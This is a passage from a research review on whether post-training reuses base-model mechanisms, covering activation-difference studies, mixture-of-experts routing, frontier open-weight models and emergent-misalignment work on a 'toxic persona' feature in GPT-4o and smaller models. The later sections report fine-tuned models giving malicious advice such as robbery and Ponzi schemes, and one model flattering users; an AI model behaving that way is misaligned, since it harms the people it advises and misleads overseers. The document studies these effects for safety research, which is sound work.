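Much of the evidence for reuse comes from models that researchers fine-tuned on one narrow kind of data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested whether these models resemble broadly trained ones. They examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, built from seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes. Six were trained on harmful advice, six to play a word-guessing game, and one acquired a preference for cats after training only on number sequences.

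The researchers ran each model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 random web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

d = mean(h_fine-tuned − h_before)

They then translated d into words and used it for steering. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data, and steering with d made the models write text that resembled that data. An automated investigator based on GPT-5 identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models when it had this information and could try five prompts. Without the information, it identified the subject for 39% of the models with 50 prompts.

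The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its error a little on all of them with a constant bias towards cakes. To test this, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned activations' component along d with the original model's component. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested, and better on ordinary text in two of them.

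Ordinary chat training left few or no such traces. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow data removed most of the traces. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, the investigator could no longer reliably identify the subject, although one of the three models learned the false facts less well.

This affects the reuse claim because a constant push in one direction is about the simplest change fine-tuning can make and the easiest to imitate by steering. If the direction already exists in the base model, a narrow experiment may show almost complete reuse. Broad post-training has to change the model in different ways for different requests, so it may need more new connections. Minder and colleagues did not measure reuse, so this is an inference from their result. Narrow training doesn't always favour reuse, since Wang and colleagues found extensive rewiring after fine-tuning on narrow mathematical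 tasks.

We can be fairly confident that narrow fine-tuning is a poor stand-in for a developer's full post-training, but much less confident that it exaggerates reuse. The same caution applies to studies of narrow fine-tuning in large models, such as OpenAI's study of persona features in GPT-4o.

### Experts and routers

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses which small networks, called experts, process each token. Fine-tuning could alter the model's behaviour just by changing which experts the router chooses. The model would then be reusing existing computation, but a comparison of activations might make that computation look new.

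Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, found that such a change could have large effects on individual features. They studied three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, each with 128 experts, of which the router uses eight per token. The output of a layer is a weighted sum of the outputs of its active experts, so the researchers could divide each SAE feature's activation among them:

contribution of an expert = router weight × (feature direction · expert output)

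In each layer, between 57% and 62% of the features had exactly one dominant expert, which supplied at least 20% of the feature's activation on average. Between 85% and 93% had one or two dominant experts. In the middle of the three layers, the largest contribution to a feature averaged 51%, although the largest router weight averaged only 23%. If fine-tuning stopped sending certain tokens to the expert that contributes most to a feature, the feature could weaken sharply on those tokens even though the expert hadn't changed.

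Researchers disagree about how coherent each expert's role is. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compared 12 MoE and dense models on 58 concepts and found that single neurons in MoE experts were better at identifying one concept each than neurons in dense models. The effect was stronger when the router used a smaller fraction of the experts. The paper describes experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX code. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert in gpt-oss-20b and grouped all the features by meaning. Each expert's features fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with 1 for a perfectly coherent expert and about 17 for random assignment.

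These findings are compatible with Zhuo and colleagues' results, because a feature can depend mainly on one expert while that expert also contributes to many unrelated features. An expert's continued use after fine-tuning therefore isn't good evidence that a particular mechanism survived, since the expert might now be active for one of those other features.

The three studies map how finished models divide up their work but don't show how fine-tuning changes the routing, so there is no good basis for predicting whether MoE designs raise or lower reuse. A useful test would be to run the fine-tuned model while forcing it to use the base model's routing choices. If the fine-tuned behaviour disappeared, routing would be an essential part of the change.

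### When theory predicts reuse

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a very simple network should reuse pretrained features and when it should learn new ones. In this *diagonal linear network*, each input has its own path to the output, and the strength of a path is the product of two weights. Pretraining makes some paths strong, and fine-tuning then has to find a set of strengths that fits the new data.

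Many sets would fit, and the initial weights determine which one training prefers. In one extreme case, training prefers the solution with the smallest total cost, where:

cost of a path = (new strength)² / |pretrained strength|

Giving a path a new strength of 1 carries a penalty of 1 if its pretrained strength was 1, and a penalty of 100 if it was 0.01. Fine-tuning therefore reuses the strong paths whenever possible. In other cases, the pretrained strengths matter less and training favors a solution with only a few active paths, whether or not pretraining used them.

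| Type of fine-tuning | What the network does | When it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse with little change | keeps the pretrained features and adjusts their strengths | the new task needs all the pretrained features |
| Reuse with refinement | favours pretrained features but selects among them | the new task needs some of the pretrained features |
| New feature learning | learns a small set of features, largely ignoring pretraining | the new task needs none of the pretrained features |
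| Neither | spreads small changes widely, ignoring pretraining | none of these cases |

A network can't have the strongest form of both reuse and selectivity. The researchers score selectivity from 1 (strongest) to 2 and dependence on pretraining from −1 (strongest) to 0. They prove that the two scores always add up to at least 1, while the strongest form of both would add up to 0.

This helps to explain why researchers found reuse on tasks the base model did well and rewiring on tasks it did badly. It also suggests that reuse should become more common as pretraining covers more of what post-training needs. But the initial weights determine which type of fine-tuning actually happens, so a network can be stuck with a type other than the one the table lists as best for the task.

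The theory describes a network very different from a language model, with one hidden layer, no attention, and no way for two inputs to interact. The researchers reset its output weights before fine-tuning, which language-model developers don't normally do, and the theory doesn't cover RL. They found effects in the predicted direction in an image classifier pretrained on 98 classes and fine-tuned on two more, and also tested transformers on modular arithmetic. The theory therefore helps explain why overlap between tasks matters, but it can't be used to make numerical predictions about a frontier model.

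Some evidence from real language models points the same way. In *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) split weight matrices into directions and strengths and found that the strongest directions hardly changed during fine-tuning. Putting the pretrained directions back into two fine-tuned versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, barely affected performance, whereas using random directions damaged it badly. The directions also changed less in models pretrained on more data when those models moved to new tasks.

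Frontier models have far more pretraining data, which is a reason to expect more reuse in them. But the weight directions stayed stable mainly because the fine-tuning updates were small, and a long RL run could make much larger ones. Yu and colleagues did find some large updates that left the directions intact, because the changes lined up with them. Stable weight directions also don't guarantee stable mechanisms, since the model can combine the same directions differently.

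### Behaviours that small models lack

Frontier models can do things that small models can't do at all, such as working through a software project that would take a person many hours. No small model contains a mechanism for this, so there is nothing to extrapolate directly.

The likely mechanism depends on what the frontier system's base model can already do. If it can do the task some of the time, RL has successes to reinforce, and reuse is a reasonable guess. If it has all the necessary skills but never combines them, post-training has to connect them. In Wang and colleagues' small-scale example of two-step arithmetic problems, nearly half of the most important connections came from the circuits for the separate steps. If the base model lacks one of the skills, ordinary RL has nothing to reinforce, so the developer would have to supply the skill through demonstrations or a curriculum. The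 theory predicts that new features would help most in this case.

Outsiders usually can't tell these cases apart, because they can't test the closed model's base version. Small-model findings are least useful here. Outsiders can study the component skills in smaller models, but evidence that each skill relies on reuse wouldn't show that the connections between the skills do.

### Which claims are likely to survive

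Some versions of the reuse claim survive these differences much better than others. From most to least likely to hold for a frontier model, they are:

| Claim | Main reason to believe it | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training uses many concepts that the base model already represents. | Base-model directions still affect fine-tuned models, and larger base models probably represent more. | Long RL might create important concepts of its own. |
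| On tasks the base model does well, supervised fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing mechanisms. | Several circuit studies agree, and the theory predicts it when tasks overlap. | Broad training may work differently from narrow training. |
| Short RL mostly makes existing solutions more frequent. | Base models often find the same solutions when they get many attempts. | An attempt can reach the right answer through a different mechanism. |
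| Post-training changes the timing and order of steps more than the steps themselves. | Steering recovers much of the gain from RL, and reasoning models move between states in a more structured way. | The new states may depend on new features. |
| Long RL also works mainly by reuse. | RL can reinforce only what the model already produces. | Curricula and very long runs may add new skills step by step. |
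| The reused mechanisms come from ordinary web text. | Early base models learned some of them this way. | Developers may have added reasoning and chat data before post-training. |
| Distillation of reasoning works mainly by reuse. | Backtracking in one distilled model relies partly on a base-model direction. | Steering recovers little of the gain from distillation. |
| Behaviours that small models lack also rely on reuse. | They may combine simpler skills that smaller models have. | No small-model mechanism exists to check. |
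| Steering would recover the same percentage of the gain as in small models. | Very little. | The percentage depends on the task, the base model's score and the steering method. |

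## Check the prediction on the largest open-weight models

Outsiders can test some of these claims directly, because several developers now publish the weights of models with a trillion parameters or more. If researchers measured reuse in one of these models, they would no longer have to extrapolate from small models to very large ones. They would still have to infer whether a closed model of similar size and ability works the same way.

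### How far open models are behind

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on Epoch's capabilities index was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a gap of 5 points on 1 September and notes that the gap resets with every release cycle. A Hugging Face report from the end of November puts the lag at two to five months on some benchmarks, according to *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

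The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Even doubled, Epoch's overall figure is only eight months.

Similar scores don't imply similar training, though. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with its full data recipe, so it is usually unclear how much worked reasoning a base model's training data contained.

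### Which models come with a base version

Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* lists no base version for the largest candidate, released in July 2026, so that model can't provide the matched pair this check needs. DeepSeek published base versions of both its V4 models, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) collection includes one for the older K2. Amazon and Mistral released their own trillion-parameter models late in 2026, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026) and Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

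| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Base version released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | none on its model card |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | yes |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | unconfirmed |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 32 billion | yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | yes (DeepSeek-V3-Base) |
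| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | yes |

Some developers withhold base models on purpose, or at least see no reason to publish them. In *base model*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user named ehartford asked the Chinese developer MiniMax for the base weights of one of its models. MiniMax replied that it had no plan to release them at the moment.

### Circuit analysis in a 70-billion-parameter model

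*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, was the first serious attempt to find a circuit in a large model. It studied how Chinchilla, a closed model with 70 billion parameters, turns knowledge of the right answer to a multiple-choice question into the right letter (A, B, C or D).

Smaller Chinchilla models couldn't pick the letter of the correct answer. On the exam questions in MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% when it had to give the letter, which is about chance, and 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% and 65%. So anyone who had studied only the smaller model would have had no mechanism to extrapolate from. The researchers suspect the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, not because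 the task is inherently hard.

Chinchilla has 5,200 attention heads and MLP blocks (the other main type of component), so patching each one separately would have taken a long time. The researchers used a shortcut:

1. The model's final scores are, apart from a scaling factor, a sum of what each component adds. One run per prompt therefore shows how much every component directly raises the score of the right letter.
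2. Averaged over 128 prompts, 45 components supplied 80% of the total positive contribution.
3. The researchers then patched these 45, first one at a time and then all together. Copying all 45 from one question into another recovered most of the model's accuracy on the first question.

The tools therefore worked at this size, but the explanation they produced was only partly right. The most interesting heads attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the correct answer and copy its letter. The researchers compressed the signals these heads use to choose a label into three dimensions without losing performance, and guessed that those dimensions encode "the nth item in a list". If that were right, the heads would work with any labels. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels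 1 to 4, Chinchilla performed poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

A mechanism can seem fully explained on the prompts used to find it, yet be more specific than that explanation suggests. Lieberum and colleagues studied one finished model and did not compare it before and after fine-tuning.

### Sparse autoencoders up to a trillion parameters

The larger projects come mostly from one company, Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in showing that they work on big models. For *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024), Goodfire researchers trained an SAE on one intermediate layer of Meta's chat model, using chat data. They found features for topics such as programming and physics, and could steer the model with some of them.

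One of their examples shows that steering can damage abilities it isn't meant to touch, which makes reuse look lower than it is when measured by gap recovered. They asked Llama about the Andromeda galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.6, the model talked like a pirate and got most facts right. At 1.0, many facts were wrong, with astronomical sizes converted to nautical units, and at 1.4 every factual claim was wrong. Another language model, grading the answers for style and coherence, still gave high marks, so a grader that doesn't check facts can hide the damage.

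Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* moved up to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. The researchers trained two SAEs, one on general reasoning and one on mathematics, and published both. They found features for behaviours such as backtracking. They also wrote that R1 seemed "qualitatively different" from non-reasoning models, based on two oddities:

- *Steering failed at the start of a reply.* It worked only after the model had written something like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", and the researchers think the model treats this opening as part of the prompt.
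- *Pushing a feature too hard sometimes restored the original behaviour.* Other models become fixated on the feature and then incoherent. R1 first went back to what it would have done anyway. The researchers suspect that it registers its own confusion and corrects course.

The researchers didn't study either effect systematically. They also didn't run the same experiments on DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built from, so we can't tell whether the oddities come from post-training, R1's size or its mixture-of-experts design. Neither oddity is evidence against reuse. A model could learn to represent the start of its reply differently while still doing all its arithmetic with features from pretraining. But the second oddity is a practical problem, because if a model compensates for interference, the removed directions will look less necessary than they are.

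In February 2026, Goodfire extended its work to a trillion-parameter model, Kimi K2 Thinking. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company's engineers collected activations from one layer of the model for three billion tokens, about half the length of English Wikipedia. The model processed text prepared in advance, which is much faster than generating it, and the engineers modified an open-source inference server to copy out the activations without slowing it down. One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines could finish in six hours. The compressed data took up about 33 terabytes.

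They then trained an SAE on these activations and used it to steer the model's reasoning while it wrote code. The post is mainly about engineering. It shows a few examples of features and steering, but no measurements of how well either worked.

All of these projects ran the tools on a large model and found components or features that influence its behaviour, but none compared the model with its base version. A backtracking feature in R1 might have already existed in DeepSeek-V3, or RL might have created it, and the published results are consistent with both possibilities. A brief search found no 2026 study that tests whether fine-tuning reuses the base model's mechanisms in any model above 200 billion parameters.

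### Choosing a pair

The best pair depends on the prediction being tested. For the RL trend in Venhoff and colleagues' series, where the reasoning models were trained by applying RL directly to a base model, the closest large equivalent is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it from DeepSeek-V3-Base using RL alone and released it alongside R1.

R1 itself is less suitable because a result for it would mix two kinds of training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of long reasoning to prevent problems that pure RL causes, such as mixed languages and repetitive loops. Without that stage, R1-Zero may write messier text, which could make its reasoning harder to sort into categories.

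DeepSeek-V4-Pro is newer and closer to the frontier, but neither trend line applies to it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained separate specialists with SFT and RL, then replaced its usual mixed RL stage with *on-policy distillation*. The model writes its own text, as in RL, and learns to match its teachers' predictions on that text, as in ordinary distillation.

The V4 pair has two further complications. First, the base model stores its parameters mostly in an 8-bit format, while the finished model stores its experts in 4 bits. Rounding to 4 bits could cause some of the differences in activations, so a researcher should first convert the base model to the same format as the finished model and measure how much the conversion alone changes the activations. Second, the finished model has several modes. On a February 2026 mathematics contest, it scored 31.7% with thinking turned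 off and 95.2% at maximum effort, so the gap to be recovered would be very different in the two modes, even though the weights are the same.

### Fixing the prediction

The small-model lines give these forecasts for R1-Zero, depending on whether total or active parameters are the right measure of size. The last column assumes a series with all seven sizes of Qwen2.5 and half the current scatter.

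| Size used | Forecast | Margin with the current four points | Margin with the better series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 671 billion total | 40% | ±79 points | ±18 points |
| 37 billion active | 60% | ±53 points | ±13 points |

The test would be almost pointless with the current series because nearly any result would fit either forecast, so the work on small models has to come first.

They also have to be measured on problems that leave room for improvement. The series used GSM8K and MATH500. DeepSeek reports that the base version of V3.2, which is the same size as V3, already scores 91.1% on GSM8K, so post-training can add less than 9 points. It scores 60.5% on MATH, which leaves up to 39.5 points. Both the forecast and the test should therefore use MATH or something harder, which may mean dropping the smallest models if they can't solve enough of the problems.

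If the prediction failed, size might not be the reason, because every model in the series is a dense Qwen and the held-out model is a mixture-of-experts DeepSeek. Adding a small mixture-of-experts model such as Qwen3-30B-A3B to the series, trained with the same RL, would show whether architecture alone shifts the result.

### Running the test

1. *Publish the forecast.* It should include the code, the problems, the rule for choosing a layer (for example, the same relative depth in every model) and the results that would count as failure.
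2. *Leave the large model alone until then.* Any tuning on it should use separate problems and the same number of attempts as each small model had.
3. *Measure gap recovered in the same way.* Report the raw scores too, for every run.
4. *Repeat the controls.* These are random directions, randomly chosen categories and the single general direction. The last one matters most, given how well it did in the first version of Venhoff and colleagues' paper.
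5. *Check that steering works in this model at all.* Give the base model a prompt with a few worked solutions, which should make it reason better. Then train directions to produce the same improvement without the prompt. The weights haven't changed, so the base model certainly has the mechanisms. If steering can't recover this gap, it can't be trusted on the other one.
6. *Remove the directions from R1-Zero.* If its accuracy hardly falls, it wasn't relying on them, or it compensated for their loss.

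Assuming the better series left both forecasts where they are, the results would mean:

| Gap recovered | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Below 22% | lower than both forecasts allow |
| 22% to 47% | fits the forecast from total parameters |
| 47% to 58% | fits both |
| 58% to 73% | fits the forecast from active parameters |
| Above 73% | higher than both forecasts allow |

A recovery below 22% would count against reuse only if the check in step 5 also succeeded, for instance by recovering at least 70% of the improvement from prompting. If it did, and removing the directions from R1-Zero also made little difference, the steered mechanisms would be neither sufficient nor necessary, and it would be hard to argue that RL had mainly reused them. If removing the directions did hurt R1-Zero, the better explanation would be the one Ward and colleagues found for backtracking, that training had connected an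 existing representation to a new behaviour.

A high recovery would also need closer examination. If the general direction did nearly as well as the full hybrid, the result would support reuse in a loose sense, but not the idea that RL teaches a model when to use each skill.

An easier experiment to try first would need no steering or new RL. Goodfire's SAEs for R1 are public, so someone could run R1 and DeepSeek-V3-Base on the same text and use the latent scaling test from Minder and colleagues to check how well R1's features fit the base model's activations. This would show only whether the features exist in the base model, but nobody seems to have published that result.

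### What it would cost

The hybrid method keeps both models in memory. At 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero take up 671 gigabytes each, or 1,342 together. That fits on 17 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, so three eight-GPU machines would leave some room for the computation. The V4-Pro pair would need at least 2,400 gigabytes, or 30 such GPUs. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Kimi K3 alone takes up 1.56 terabytes, so it would need 20 of these GPUs, not counting its base model.

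A rough estimate of the time for the R1-Zero pair is:

| Step | Tokens | Tokens per second | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero writes answers to about 12,000 questions | 100 million | 2,000 | 14 |
| R1-Zero reads them back to collect activations | 100 million | 14,000 | 2 |
| Train three sets of steering directions | 60 million | 1,400 | 12 |
| Answer 500 problems in seven conditions, three times each | 53 million | 500 | 29 |

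Only the reading speed is a published figure, and it comes from Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a similar number of active parameters. The other speeds and the token counts are guesses, meant to be cautious. Together, these figures give 57 hours on 24 GPUs, or about 1,400 GPU-hours, compared with 480 for Goodfire's harvest. Failed runs and debugging could easily multiply the 1,400 by five. Even then, the total would be about 7,000 GPU-hours, or $21,000 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour.

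The engineering is probably the harder part. Training the directions requires backpropagating through a 671-billion-parameter model, and inference servers like the one Goodfire adapted aren't built for that. The better small-model series would also cost extra.

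## Weigh what developers report about their own models

The developer of a closed model has its weights and usually its earlier checkpoints, so it can look for reuse directly instead of relying on a surrogate. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published relevant work. OpenAI's study of GPT-4o is the most useful because outsiders have since looked for the same mechanism in small open models.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

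Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give malicious answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. (This is a different Wang from the one who studied arithmetic circuits.)

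The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, with answers that were correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on each set. When they asked a copy trained on wrong car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

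To find the mechanism, they compared GPT-4o before and after this training:

1. *Train an SAE.* They used the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model and text from its pretraining data. The SAE had 2.1 million features, of which 64 could be active at once.
2. *Rank the features.* They ran the ordinary chat version of GPT-4o and nine misaligned copies on 44 prompts that tend to bring out bad behaviour. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen and kept the top 1,000.
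3. *Steer with each one.* They added each of the 1,000 directions to the chat model at the same strength. They took the 40 that caused the most misalignment and tried 15 strengths for each, using the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. *Steer the other way.* This left ten features. Adding them made the chat model misaligned, and subtracting them made the misaligned copies behave better.

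The strongest of the ten features responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. In chats, it responds most to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm or satire.

They propose that the model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. A villain gives bad advice about everything, so playing the villain makes bad car advice easier to predict, and the model also picks up the villain's other habits. In an experiment that directly supports this, they steered the chat model towards the toxic persona without training it, and its prediction error fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on nearly every set of correct advice. Gradient descent could therefore reduce the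 error on wrong advice by strengthening the toxic persona feature.

The misalignment was also easy to reverse. The researchers gave a model trained on insecure code 35 more training steps, with four examples of secure code in each, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training it on the same amount of correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5%, but the toxic persona feature did not fully return to its original level. Normal behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's internals have recovered.

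They also produced emergent misalignment with RL in the reasoning model o3-mini. A reward is a single number, so it gives a model much less to copy than thousands of written answers do. The researchers suggest that the training may have drawn on a representation the model already had. Some of the resulting models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. The o3-mini evidence is only behavioural, since the SAE comparison was done on GPT-4o.

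### What the SAE could have missed

The study is good evidence that features from pretraining became stronger and that they influence the misaligned behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that fine-tuning added nothing new, because the SAE learned its features from the base model. If fine-tuning created a new feature, the SAE would have no direction for it, and the feature would end up in the part of the activation the SAE fails to reconstruct.

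Suppose that fine-tuning moves an activation 3 units along the toxic persona direction and 4 units along a new direction at right angles to it. The squared change is 3² + 4² = 25. The toxic persona would rank first even though it accounts for only 9/25, or 36%, of that total, and the other 64% would not appear in the ranking.

In the steering experiments, subtracting the toxic persona suppressed the misalignment, so a new feature probably could not produce much of it alone. But a new feature could activate the toxic persona. The model would then be reusing an old representation through a new connection, as Ward and colleagues found for backtracking. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuning was brief and narrow, and that other tools, such as crosscoders, might be needed to study longer training.

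OpenAI could settle most of this with one more experiment:

1. Have the chat model and a misaligned copy read the same text, and record how their activations differ.
2. Split the difference into the part that the base model's SAE can reconstruct and the remainder.
3. Add each part separately to the chat model. As a control, add random changes of the same size.
4. Remove each part separately from the misaligned copy.

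If the reconstructed part caused nearly all the misalignment and the remainder had no more effect than the random changes, the case for reuse would be strong. If the remainder had a larger effect, OpenAI would have to check whether it was new, because an SAE misses some of the base model's features too. OpenAI could train a second dictionary on both models, with the corrections that crosscoders need, and test whether the features behind the remainder were already active in the base model.

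*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes extracting the persona directions before any misaligned copy of the model exists, then testing them against random directions. Extracting them first avoids the circular argument of finding a direction in a misaligned model and then treating it as the cause of the misalignment.

Amplified personas may also be only part of the explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful fine-tuning also makes a model worse at keeping different characters apart. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to preserve the questionnaire answers it originally gave as each character. If the assistant still became malicious, amplifying an existing persona would be enough to explain the change; otherwise, damage to the model's other personas would probably be part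 of the mechanism.

### OpenAI's second method

Ranking features by how much they changed can also miss important ones, since the features that change most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried ranking them by their estimated effect on the output instead. The estimate for one feature at one token is:

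effect of removal ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient g measures how the error in predicting a particular reply changes as the activation changes. For example, if the gradient along d is −0.2 and the activation is 3 units above average in that direction, removing the feature would raise the error by about 0.6, so the feature was making that reply more likely.

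They took a model fine-tuned on wrong health information and collected 35 pairs of good and bad replies to the same prompts. They ranked features by how much more they contributed to the bad reply than to the good one. The top 100 features by this measure included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by change in activation.

They expect the older method to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, where a model learns many things at once. This is a problem for anyone extending the GPT-4o result, because ordinary post-training is broad. A developer who used the older method on a full post-training run might find many features that had grown stronger but miss the ones that mattered.

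The second method also ranked a different feature as strongest, one for provocative, over-the-top writing. The same feature was strongest in a separate model that agreed with users when it shouldn't have. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not name either model, so it is hard to tell whether the method or the model explains the difference from the toxic persona result. The broad claim that existing character-like features drive misalignment is safer to extrapolate than the claim that one particular feature does.

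### The same features in small models

Arditi and Chen (2025) found similar features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. These included features for fictional villains, sadism and psychological manipulation. Removing ten features from one layer of each model made misaligned answers considerably rarer but did not eliminate them.

Two of their results complicate the comparison with GPT-4o. Many of the same features also rose, though by less, when they trained the models on *good* medical advice. A rise in one of these features is therefore weak evidence of harmful training unless it exceeds the rise from harmless training. They also found substantially fewer misalignment features with SAEs trained on pretraining text than with SAEs trained on chats. OpenAI used pretraining text, so its SAE may have missed some features that were already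 in the chat model.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to four chat models (one Llama, one Qwen and two Gemmas) with 7 to 27 billion parameters. It compared each misaligned model with a copy trained on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes caused by the subject matter.

The researchers chose 126 features whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, and 25 of them (20%) could make a well-behaved model misaligned. In Gemma 3 27B, a feature for harmful jailbreak characters, which the researchers compare to the toxic persona in GPT-4o, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning that model on bad advice. Features picked at random from the same list of strongly shifted features had almost no effect in the three models for which the researchers report this control.

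Steering in the other direction worked less consistently. One Gemma 2 feature cut misalignment to about 1%, but the features that best caused misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably remove it. A feature can therefore be enough to produce a behaviour without being the one that fine-tuning used. As Dupre la Tour and Mossing would predict, how far a feature shifted also didn't correlate with how well it steered the model.

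### Where the features came from

Vetter and colleagues then looked for text that might have produced these features in the models. The models' pretraining data is not public, so the researchers used a million web documents from an open collection as a stand-in and ranked them by how strongly each one activated a feature. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of abuse and coercion, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

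They fine-tuned Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama on documents of this kind, with an invented user question before each one. This caused little misalignment but made many answers incoherent. They also had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same documents. After training on these, up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned and few were incoherent, compared with 4.0% misaligned after training on questions and answers based on random documents.

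The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may connect the model's existing representation of a persona to the assistant, rather than teach the model a new persona. This would explain why stories about villains are a poor way to produce a villainous assistant. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-4o. Flawed human-written answers barely activated the toxic persona feature, and training on them made GPT-4o noticeably misaligned only when it was also becoming incoherent.

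The search shows only which texts activate the features now, not whether these documents created them. Testing the cause would require pretraining a model with and without such documents. Vetter and colleagues also note that their method can identify only existing features that grew stronger or weaker, so it has the same limitation as the GPT-4o study.

### A transplant between models

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, offer better evidence that the persona existed before the harmful training. They used Qwen2.5-32B, whose base and Instruct versions are both public. They calculated a persona direction by subtracting a fine-tuned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones, then added the direction to a model that had only pretraining in common with the fine-tuned one.

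The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, and the figure excludes one training run that produced too few misaligned answers to calculate a direction. But the direction evidently had a similar meaning in a model that had never had the harmful fine-tuning. The researchers could also use the base model's activations to tell misaligned from aligned text fairly well (AUC 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

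However, fine-tuning did not always use the persona. With LoRA, training on insecure code made the Instruct model broadly misaligned, and the effect was largest when the *rank*, which limits how complex the changes to the weights can be, was lowest:

| Training on insecure code | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% |
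| All weights | 0.3% |

When the researchers trained all the weights, the model still learned to write insecure code, but its activations moved slightly away from the persona direction. They think a model can't easily learn the narrow skill from scratch through a small update, so it reuses the persona, whereas a full update has enough capacity for it to learn the skill separately. If that is right, experiments with LoRA, which Vetter and colleagues used throughout, could exaggerate how much a developer's full fine-tuning relies on reuse.

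GPT-4o doesn't fit this pattern. Drake and Eberstadt point out that OpenAI used full fine-tuning, yet training on insecure code still made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. They hypothesize that writing insecure code may be closer to general malice in GPT-4o's representations than in Qwen's, but nobody outside OpenAI can test this.

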